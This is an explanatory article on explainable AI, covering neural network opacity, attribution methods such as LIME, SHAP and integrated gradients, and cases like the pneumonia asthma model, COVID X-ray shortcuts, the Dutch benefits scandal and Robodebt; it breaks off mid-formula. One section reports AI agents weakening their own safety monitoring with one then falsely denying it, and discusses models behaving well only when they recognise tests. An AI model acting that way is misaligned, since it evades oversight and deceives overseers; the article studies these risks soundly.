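# Explainable AI and verified explanations of neural networks

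## What explainable AI tries to achieve

Explainable AI is research that aims to give people the reasons for what an AI system does. In *VeriX*, an introduction to a tool for explaining neural networks, Wu (2024) defines explainability as a system's ability to communicate the reasons for its behaviour in terms that people can understand. Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, language models and much automated scoring, are the reason for most of this research. Older logic-based systems ran on explicit rules. Deng and Rivera, in *Explainability and Interpretability in AI Systems*, a lecture for Stanford students, describe the reasoning of such systems as transparent, because an engineer could trace a conclusion back from rule to rule. A neural network instead acquires its rules through training, in a form that people cannot read.

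The University of Cambridge's master's-level module *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* divides explainable AI research into explaining a model's predictions, designing networks that are interpretable from the start, and reverse-engineering the computations inside a trained model, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function. Its input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, or a patient's age and blood pressure. Its output is a list of scores, one for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A network that classifies handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

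Between input and output sit layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned number (a weight), adds the results together with one more learned number (a bias), and in the commonest design passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Take an invented lender's network with two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, x₁, is the length of the applicant's account history, and the second, x₂, is the record of missed payments. The network has two neurons and two class scores:

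h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
grant = h₁
refuse = 3h₂ + 0.2

For an applicant with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the first neuron outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0. "Grant" scores 0.8 and "refuse" scores 0.2, so the lender grants the loan. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, the neurons output 0 and 0.6. "Grant" scores 0 and "refuse" scores 2.0, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone can understand this network with a pencil, but a digit reader with a single layer of 100 neurons between its pixels and its scores already has 79,510 weights and biases, and large networks have billions. During training, an algorithm adjusts all of them in small steps until the right class gets the highest score more often on examples with known answers. The owner can print all these numbers, but that will not help them understand the network. The lender's network shows part of the reason.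 The weight 3 has no influence on the first applicant's scores, because the neuron it multiplies is at zero, but it decides the second applicant's case. A weight's importance therefore depends on which neurons are active, and 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive. Ordinary training also does nothing to tie a neuron to an idea that a person would recognise, such as "unreliable payer" or "closed loop at the top of the digit".

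A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its workings why it gave an output. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a company that publishes a secret model ends the secrecy but leaves the model as opaque as before.

### Who asks, and what they need

"Explain this output" is a different request depending on who makes it.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. A network can give right answers for a reason that will stop working later, and test scores alone may not reveal this. One system Wu examined uses pictures from a camera on an aircraft's right wing to estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from the middle of the taxiway. Its developers would want to know whether the estimate depends on the painted centreline or on something that appeared alongside it in the training pictures. Deng and Rivera add that explanations give developers control, because someone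 who knows which features and internal representations drive an output also has an idea of where to intervene.

An operator has to decide, often quickly, whether to rely on a single output. A dermatologist who is shown a suggested diagnosis, for example, can also examine the patient, so an explanation is useful to her if it gives her something to compare with what she sees and sometimes a reason to overrule the system. Even a clear explanation does harm if it raises her confidence in wrong diagnoses as much as in right ones.

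A person affected by an automated decision wants to know whether to accept it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, says that someone in her place would need to know the purpose of the system, the specific data about her that went into it, any other inputs, and how these led to the result. BEUC takes the underlying principle from the legal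 scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued that a person's other rights determine what an explanation has to contain. For example, people must be able to see errors to use a right to correct them, and to see which factors counted to use a right against discrimination.

A refused customer may also want to know what would have changed the result. The lender's network above allows an exact answer. With the same account history, the second applicant would have received the loan if the missed-payments feature had been below 0.2 instead of at 0.8.

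An overseer, such as a regulator or a safety board, needs to know how the system will behave in cases that have not come up yet. The University of Cambridge considers explanation part of AI safety because opacity limits people's ability to anticipate, detect and correct undesirable behaviour before it causes harm. An explanation of a single past decision is weak evidence for this purpose. For example, even a perfect explanation of the first loan decision above would not reveal the neuron that produced the second.

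### One decision or the whole model

The overseer and the refused customer want explanations of different scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and sometimes inputs close to it. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Most explanation methods are local because a complete global explanation of a large network is generally too long to read. People make mistakes when they read a local explanation as a global one. "Your missed payments led to the refusal" can be true for one applicant and false for another, even when the same network decides both cases.

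One way to get the global view is to use a model that people can read in the first place, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, one that somebody makes after training for a model that was not built to be readable. (The vocabulary here is a mess. Deng and Rivera use "explainability" for giving understandable justifications and "interpretability" for understanding how weights and features determine the output, while others reserve "interpretable" for models that are readable by design.)

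Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her first argument is that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, and the user usually can't tell which. She argued that if it is wrong in one case in ten, people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model either.

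Rudin's second argument is that people overestimate how much performance they would lose by switching to readable models. She argued that the difference is often negligible on structured data with meaningful features, whereas the common view, which Deng and Rivera teach, is that more complex systems tend to perform better and to be harder to explain. Her example was a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of prior offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as a proprietary score used in American courts. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs as well.

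The second argument holds up well for the kind of data Rudin had in mind, which is used in credit scoring and much of criminal justice. It is weaker for images, sound and language. A rule about the brightness of pixel 341 is readable but meaningless to people, so the model has to build its own intermediate concepts from the raw features, which makes it opaque again. Rudin and her colleagues have designed image networks that justify a classification by pointing to similar patches of training images, but the comparison still runs inside a neural network.

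The first argument applies only to explanations that imitate the model, that is, simple stand-ins that are supposed to give the same outputs. An explanation can instead state one limited fact about the model. For example, in the lender's network, with the first applicant's account history fixed at 0.6, no value of the missed-payments feature between 0.2 and 0.6 turns the grant into a refusal, because the "grant" score is at least 0.6 and the "refuse" score stays at 0.2. That statement is much smaller than the network and has no exceptions within its range. Rudin's dilemma does not rule out such statements, though it remains a separate question whether anyone can find and check them for networks of useful size.

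### Plausible or faithful

An explanation is plausible when its reader finds it convincing, and faithful when it matches what the model computes. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Wu gives the example of a diagnostic model for dermatologists, explained as relying solely on the patient's skin lesions (plaques, pustules, ulcers). If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones receive different diagnoses, the explanation is false and may hide a bias in the model. It is dangerous because it is plausible, since a dermatologist would rely on lesions herself and so has no reason to look further.

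Faithful explanations can look wrong. When Wu's tool explained why a network read a picture as the digit 2, the explanation included patches of black background as well as the white strokes. People tend to ignore the background, but the network's answer depended on it because white pixels along the left or in the middle could have made the picture a 0 or a 3.

Asking readers is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is true. Users can report only whether it makes sense to them, because they cannot see the computation it describes. A developer who chooses among explanation methods by user satisfaction will end up with the one whose explanations seem most plausible. Deng and Rivera's recommendation to involve the people concerned in evaluating explanations, and to design explanations that end-users can understand, is sensible advice about clarity.

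European law favours faithful explanations, at least on paper. In the Austrian customer's case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. The official heading of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), lists verification of the information's accuracy among its subjects. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds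 a right set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system and that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. According to its text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the Act that July, left this date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists these uses as including employment, education and access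 to essential services. The right is of doubtful use until those rules apply, and systems already on the market by that date mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

Introductory courses on AI safety tend to divide explainability by how much of the model one can see. In CS 120, Stanford (2024) taught methods for looking inside a network under the title "Full Access" and, two weeks later, held a separate session called "What If I Have A Black Box? Explainability and Interpretability". Stanford (2025) held a single session on interpretability, followed two days later by one that included formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property.

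An explanation like the dermatologist's needs proof because "The lesions alone settle the diagnosis" is a claim about every patient with those lesions, whatever their other features. A tester can try to refute it by changing the skin tone in a patient's record and running the model again. One changed diagnosis refutes the claim, but unchanged diagnoses prove it only if the tester has tried every combination of the other features. If the record holds fifty other features with only two possible values each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. Age and pixel brightness take many more than two values. An expert's agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible, and a second explanation method may share the faults of the first, so neither establishes that the explanation is true.

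## How an unreadable decision rule can lead to disaster

Unreadable weights lead to serious harm only if several other things also go wrong, usually in the same order.

Training favours right answers whatever the reason for them, so a network can learn a rule based on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the data. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Suppose a hospital X-rays its infected patients lying in bed and everyone else standing up. A network that only distinguishes lying from standing will do very well on these pictures. It will also do well in the usual test, on pictures that the developers set aside beforehand, because those come from the same hospital. Somebody might object to the rule if it were readable, but with an opaque rule the developers have little to go on besides the excellent test score.

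Then an organisation uses the system on a great many people, or for decisions where a single error is grave. Doctors make different mistakes, so a patient whom one doctor misjudges may do better with another, but every copy of a model will misjudge that patient in the same way.

The shortcut stops working when conditions later change, for example when the hospital starts to X-ray infected patients standing up. The operators get no warning, because the network still returns scores in the same format, and they are often just as high. When people notice the harm, investigators have no written rule to find and delete. They can retrain the network on better data, but they can't read the new rule either, so they may replace one shortcut with another without knowing it.

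Real cases rarely contain every link of this chain, and the one that researchers cite most often stopped before it reached a patient.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset, the neural network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted features.

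The project also tried a method that learns readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This pattern in the records was real, because doctors had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because it would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

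Although nobody found the asthma rule in the network's weights, Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network must have learned it too, since it had learned from the same kind of data. The project could have fixed this fault, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which might have led the network to rate pregnancy as protective. Instead, the project used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing a single weight.

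Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They fitted a readable model that adds up one curve for each of the 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at every curve and delete or redraw it. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data it was readable without performing worse than the simpler model. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk on this work, adds that the 1990s network had probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart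 disease, which the rule-based system had no rules about.

No one was harmed in this case. The readable models learned the bad pattern too, so opacity did not cause it, but opacity is why the team had to abandon the neural network when they could repair a readable model. The later findings also show how much luck was involved. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows, and it was discovered only because someone had trained a readable model alongside the network. The same doctors might have missed a strange pattern in an obscure laboratory value, even if they could read it.

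### X-ray classifiers that recognised where a picture came from

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they had learned.

The weak point was the training data for the published systems, in which the pictures of infected patients typically came from one source and all the others from a different one. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement in their first dataset. They took the X-rays of infected patients from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the rest from an archive of 112,120 from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in that dataset.

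The networks did very well on new pictures from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on pictures from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish pictures, expecting fewer shortcuts because the infected and uninfected patients came from one region. These networks also did well on new pictures from their own source but badly on pictures from elsewhere.

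The team checked two possible innocent causes of the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size did not explain it. The team also considered that many of the Spanish patients may have tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, which would make their X-rays harder for anyone to read. But the drop remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

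To see what the networks were using, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest attributions. (An attribution is a score meant to measure how much a feature contributed to an output.) The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the shoulders, the edges of the picture, and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

To check the heat maps, the researchers edited the X-rays and ran the networks again. In one pair of images, they swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the infected patient's score as much as the marker swap had, and only four did so for the uninfected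 patient. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits are much better evidence than a heat map because they show directly that the output depends on something with no medical meaning.

Testing a network in a new hospital can miss such faults. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in unfamiliar hospitals as well as familiar ones. If infected patients are more often men in both kinds of hospital, a network that relies partly on sex will look accurate in both. The team concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

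These models were laboratory replicas, and the study reports no injured patient. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, said such shortcuts could lead to wrong diagnoses if hospitals deployed the models. The actual harm was mostly wasted research, at a time when a working tool would have been valuable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic revealed a lack of imaging models fit for clinical use, and that shortcuts were a major reason.

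Bad data caused most of the harm, and people can find bad data without understanding the network that learned from it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes "detective" networks that each look for one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If a detective network can distinguish infected from uninfected patients by that property alone, the dataset contains the shortcut. The networks found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. More careful data collection would have prevented much of the problem. But a detective network finds only the shortcut that somebody thought to look for, and the original developers could miss the others because their own networks were opaque.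 If those networks had produced a readable list of rules, anyone would have quickly rejected a rule that relied on the lettering in the corner of an x-ray.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did far more damage than either medical one, and it is also harder to blame on opacity.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm trained on past applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials saw that an application's score was high but got no information about why.

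Most links of the chain are present in this case. If past officials had been too suspicious of foreign parents, the model would have learned that suspicion from their classifications, and a test against the same classifications would have counted it as accuracy. The tax authority applied the model across the whole country. An innocent parent's high score looked the same as a fraudster's, so a reviewer had no sign of the mistake. Parents often could not find out what they were accused of, which made it nearly impossible to prove their innocence. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

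Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their savings and homes. Youth services took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though it is disputed how many of those removals the debts caused. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

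Most of this would have happened with a readable model, or with no model. The debts were so large because the authority read the law as all or nothing, an interpretation that the highest administrative court approved until October 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her own contribution could owe the whole €10,000. Many accusations did not begin with a risk score. In 2014, for example, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used. The earliest victims were harmed years before the model existed.

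People had chosen nationality as a feature; the algorithm had not discovered it in the data. Anyone who saw the list of features could have objected, so that part of the failure was due to secrecy. Opacity explains a narrower part. The reviewing official saw a score without the reason for it, so he could not notice that the reason was a bad one. This mattered because he was the main safeguard between the score and the family. But showing the reason for each score would not have changed how the law treated a parent once an official had found a missing receipt.

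### What good behaviour in tests leaves open

These systems could only produce a score. Opacity is a more serious problem in AI systems that plan and act, such as the agents that now write software and operate computers on their own. Developers worry about misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Their main evidence against misalignment is that the system behaves well in tests.

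Good behaviour in tests fits more than one explanation. Suppose a system has one of two decision rules: it follows its instructions because of what they are meant to achieve, or it follows them only when somebody seems to be checking. With either rule, it will pass every test that it can recognise as a test. If a developer starts out thinking the first rule is nine times as likely as the second, she should still think so after a thousand such passes, because each pass was equally likely under both rules. Only a test in which the rules lead to different behaviour can tell her which one the system has. She may not know how to build such a test, or may not dare to if the behaviour differs only when the system has access to something dangerous.

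A capable language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which an X-ray classifier cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, based on evidence that includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. The report lists as a limitation that the models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

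In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though the company made no redactions. If a system is safe because its capability is low, that assurance no longer holds once the system improves enough, and the developer then needs to know why it behaves well.

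Bad behaviour can be just as hard to explain. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be a harmless excess of persistence, but said that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The incidents are weak evidence of anything sinister, but they put the company in the position described at the end of the chain. A developer who doesn't know why an agent did something can block that action but can't tell whether the cause is still there.

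A hospital can hire a surgeon on her record without reading her mind because it knows a great deal about how people's conduct carries over from one situation to the next, and it can assume that she resembles other surgeons in most respects. Developers have only a few years' experience of how far the good behaviour of AI systems carries over, and they replace their models every few months. Tests therefore leave more doubt about whether a system is misaligned than they seem to, although this is no reason to think that a well-behaved system is secretly misaligned. How much doubt remains depends on how likely a bad rule was before testing, and experts disagree about that. Researchers have begun to look inside the models for the reasons behind their behaviour, but the methods are still new.

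### Robodebt, a disaster with a readable formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a readable rule can still be unsafe. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was used to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office only had records of what employers had paid them over a longer period, usually a year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

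Simple arithmetic reveals the error. Suppose a student is out of work for 13 fortnights, receives benefits and truthfully reports no income, and then works for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The averaging makes it look as if she hid A$500 in every fortnight in which she received benefits. Under the scheme, people in her position had to disprove this, often with payslips from years before, and if they could not, the government demanded money they had never owed.

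When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

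None of this harm came from an opaque model. Government lawyers had seen the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, and several tribunal decisions later explained why averaging could not prove a debt, but officials carried on. Robodebt did resemble the other cases in scale. Staff had once examined discrepancies by hand, and automation let the government send about as many notices in a week as it had previously sent in a year.

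So a readable rule can still lead to disaster, and it protects people only if someone with the power to stop it is willing to read it and act. In this case the explanation was available from the start, which suggests that explanations may not be enough to prevent the next scandal of this kind. The simplicity of the formula still helped, because it let the lawyers and tribunals identify the fault, and this eventually brought the scheme down in court. With an opaque model, the same critics would first have had to prove that there was a fault at all.

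### Whether testing can replace explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London argues against the demand for explanation, because doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody fully understands how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors are justified in using these drugs because careful trials showed that they work. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them and turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that if an opaque model is demonstrably more accurate than a readable one, insisting on the readable one will harm some patients for the sake of a causal explanation that may well be wrong.

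This argument is good enough to reject a blanket rule against opaque models, but it depends on what the tests cover. A test measures how often a system errs on cases like those in the test. If a model makes no mistake in 3,000 independent cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000 for cases drawn in the same way. The general rule is three divided by the number of cases. The test alone supports no such figure for cases drawn in a different way. Testing is also poorly suited to very rare disasters, since ruling out an error rate above one in ten million takes about 30 million cases without a mistake.

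London accepts the first of these limits. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which it has been validated. The disagreement is therefore about how often anyone can know that the conditions of use match those of the test, and the earlier cases support different answers.

In the pneumonia case, more testing on set-aside records would never have exposed the asthma rule. The asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care and survived, so their records would have supported the rule. The model was accurate for patients whom doctors treated as usual, but the project was meant to change how doctors treated them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that such a model is right for a health insurer who wants to predict which patients will die under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.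 London could answer that the proper test is a clinical trial in which the model's advice determines who goes home. Such a trial would test the model under the conditions of use, but it would also have put asthmatics in danger. The 1990s project considered such a trial before deciding that the network was too risky to include.

The X-ray case gives London's view more support, because testing in another region showed that something was badly wrong without any need for an explanation. Still, a hospital can rely on a shortcut only as long as the circumstance behind it lasts, even if a strict follower of London might ask what is wrong with one that gives right answers in every hospital. If nobody knows what that circumstance is, nobody knows what to monitor. Aspirin is different because the molecule stays the same and human bodies change very little from one decade to the next, whereas scanners,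 patient populations and hospital routines change all the time.

Hospitals can make up for some of this by continuing to test after deployment, as drug regulators do. This works when the correct answer becomes known soon and reliably, such as when a laboratory result follows an X-ray within days. But a benefits office that wrongly labels a parent a fraudster may not discover the mistake for years, and a capable AI agent's first clear failure might already be a disaster.

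London's position is therefore strongest for narrow tasks in stable surroundings with quick feedback. Elsewhere, people need a correct explanation of what a decision depends on. Some of the saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues produced highlighted the lungs, and a radiologist who saw only those would have trusted the network more than if she had seen no explanation.

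## How the common explanation methods work and where they fail

The best-known methods for explaining a trained model date from 2016 to 2018. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature an attribution, while Anchors produces a rule that is supposed to be enough to determine the prediction. People still use all four. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a taxonomy and a reporting checklist for attribution methods, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests LIME and a version of SHAP on image networks. The Alan Turing Institute warns on its Anchors page that the method needs extensive sampling.

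### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which can explain any model because it only runs the model and doesn't use its weights. LIME starts with one input, divided into parts that people can recognise. For a picture, these parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.

LIME greys out a random selection of patches, runs the network on the altered picture and records the score for the class in question. It repeats this thousands of times. Then it fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, to the recorded scores. Altered pictures that are close to the original count for more in the fit. LIME looks for the g that minimises

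Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original picture, f(z) is the network's score for the altered picture z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. D measures the distance between the two pictures, and σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the sum g short, for example by ruling out any sum with more than ten patches. The output is one number for each patch in the sum, positive if the patch raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

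In the lender's network, the "refuse" score near the second applicant (x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.8) is exactly 0.2 − 3x₁ + 3x₂, so a good linear fit there has slopes of −3 and 3. These slopes are wrong for the first applicant (x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4). If his missed-payments feature rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the fit would predict that the "refuse" score rises by 0.3, but the score would stay the same because the neuron behind it outputs zero. A fit with a large σ would draw on applicants from both regions, and its slopes would be wrong for both.

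Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features per input, so that the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. They also noted that no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and that a weighted sum may not fit a model that is highly nonlinear even near the input. LIME also samples at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty introduced when LIME fits its model.

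### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory that divides a team's earnings among its members. In SHAP the features are the members and the network's output is the earnings. Let v(S) be the output one would expect when knowing only the features in the set S. With n features in all, the attribution of feature i is

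φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when it reveals feature i, and averages this over all possible orders.

With two features there are only two orders. Take the second applicant's "refuse" score of 2.0, and suppose that the average applicant has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. One shortcut that Lundberg and Lee allow is to fill in an unknown feature with its average, which gives

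v(nothing known) = 0.2
v(x₁ known) = 0.5
v(x₂ known) = 1.1
v(both known) = 2.0

φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0.2) + ½(2.0 − 1.1) = 0.6
φ₂ = ½(1.1 − 0.2) + ½(2.0 − 0.5) = 1.2

So her short account history contributed 0.6 and her missed payments 1.2. Together they account for the whole 1.8 difference between her score and the average applicant's. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that always add up in this way, assign zero to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's attribution when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

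The exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and a digit picture with 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ such sets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore evaluates a sample of sets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, weighting the sets so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It usually treats the features as independent of one another. The network may then score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year account history, and those scores affect the explanation of a real person's score.

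### Integrated gradients, and why methods disagree

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone increases slightly. It takes little computation but can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

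Their remedy was to add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many features there are. The attributions again add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

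With the average applicant as the baseline, the neuron behind the "refuse" score becomes active a quarter of the way along the line. Over the remaining three quarters, the gradients are −3 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The attributions are therefore −0.3 × −3 × 0.75 = 0.675 for account history and 0.5 × 3 × 0.75 = 1.125 for missed payments. SHAP gave 0.6 and 1.2 for the same applicant, network and baseline.

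Explanation methods can disagree widely about the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a model that outputs the smaller of two features. For feature values of 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first feature, while the Shapley method credits half to each. They called the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows several methods applied to one prediction that a real network made about a retinal scan. Some of the resulting maps highlight a narrow region near the bottom of the image, while others highlight much of it.

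The scores also depend on the baseline. If the lender compares the second applicant with the first applicant instead of the average one, both methods give 0.9 to each feature. All of these numbers are correct by their own definitions. But a refused customer who asks how much her account history counted could be told 0.6, 0.675 or 0.9, depending on the choice of method and baseline, which has nothing to do with how the lender's network works.

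### Anchors and SIS

A reader of a LIME explanation cannot tell which other inputs it applies to. LIME's inventors measured the effect of this in a study with 26 students, who had to predict what a model would do on new inputs and could answer "I don't know". In one task, a model answered questions about a picture. Without an explanation, the students made a prediction 40 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent of those predictions were right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made a prediction 72 per cent of the time, but only 58 per cent of those were right. In the other three tasks, LIME improved their accuracy.

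*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explaining a model's predictions with rules that have a clear range of application. One rule was that if a review contains the words "not" and "bad", the model will call it positive. In the paper's user study, when students predicted the model's output after seeing one such rule, they were right at least 93 per cent of the time in every task.

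The precision of a rule A is the share of altered inputs satisfying A that receive the same prediction as the original. Anchors accepts a rule if

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

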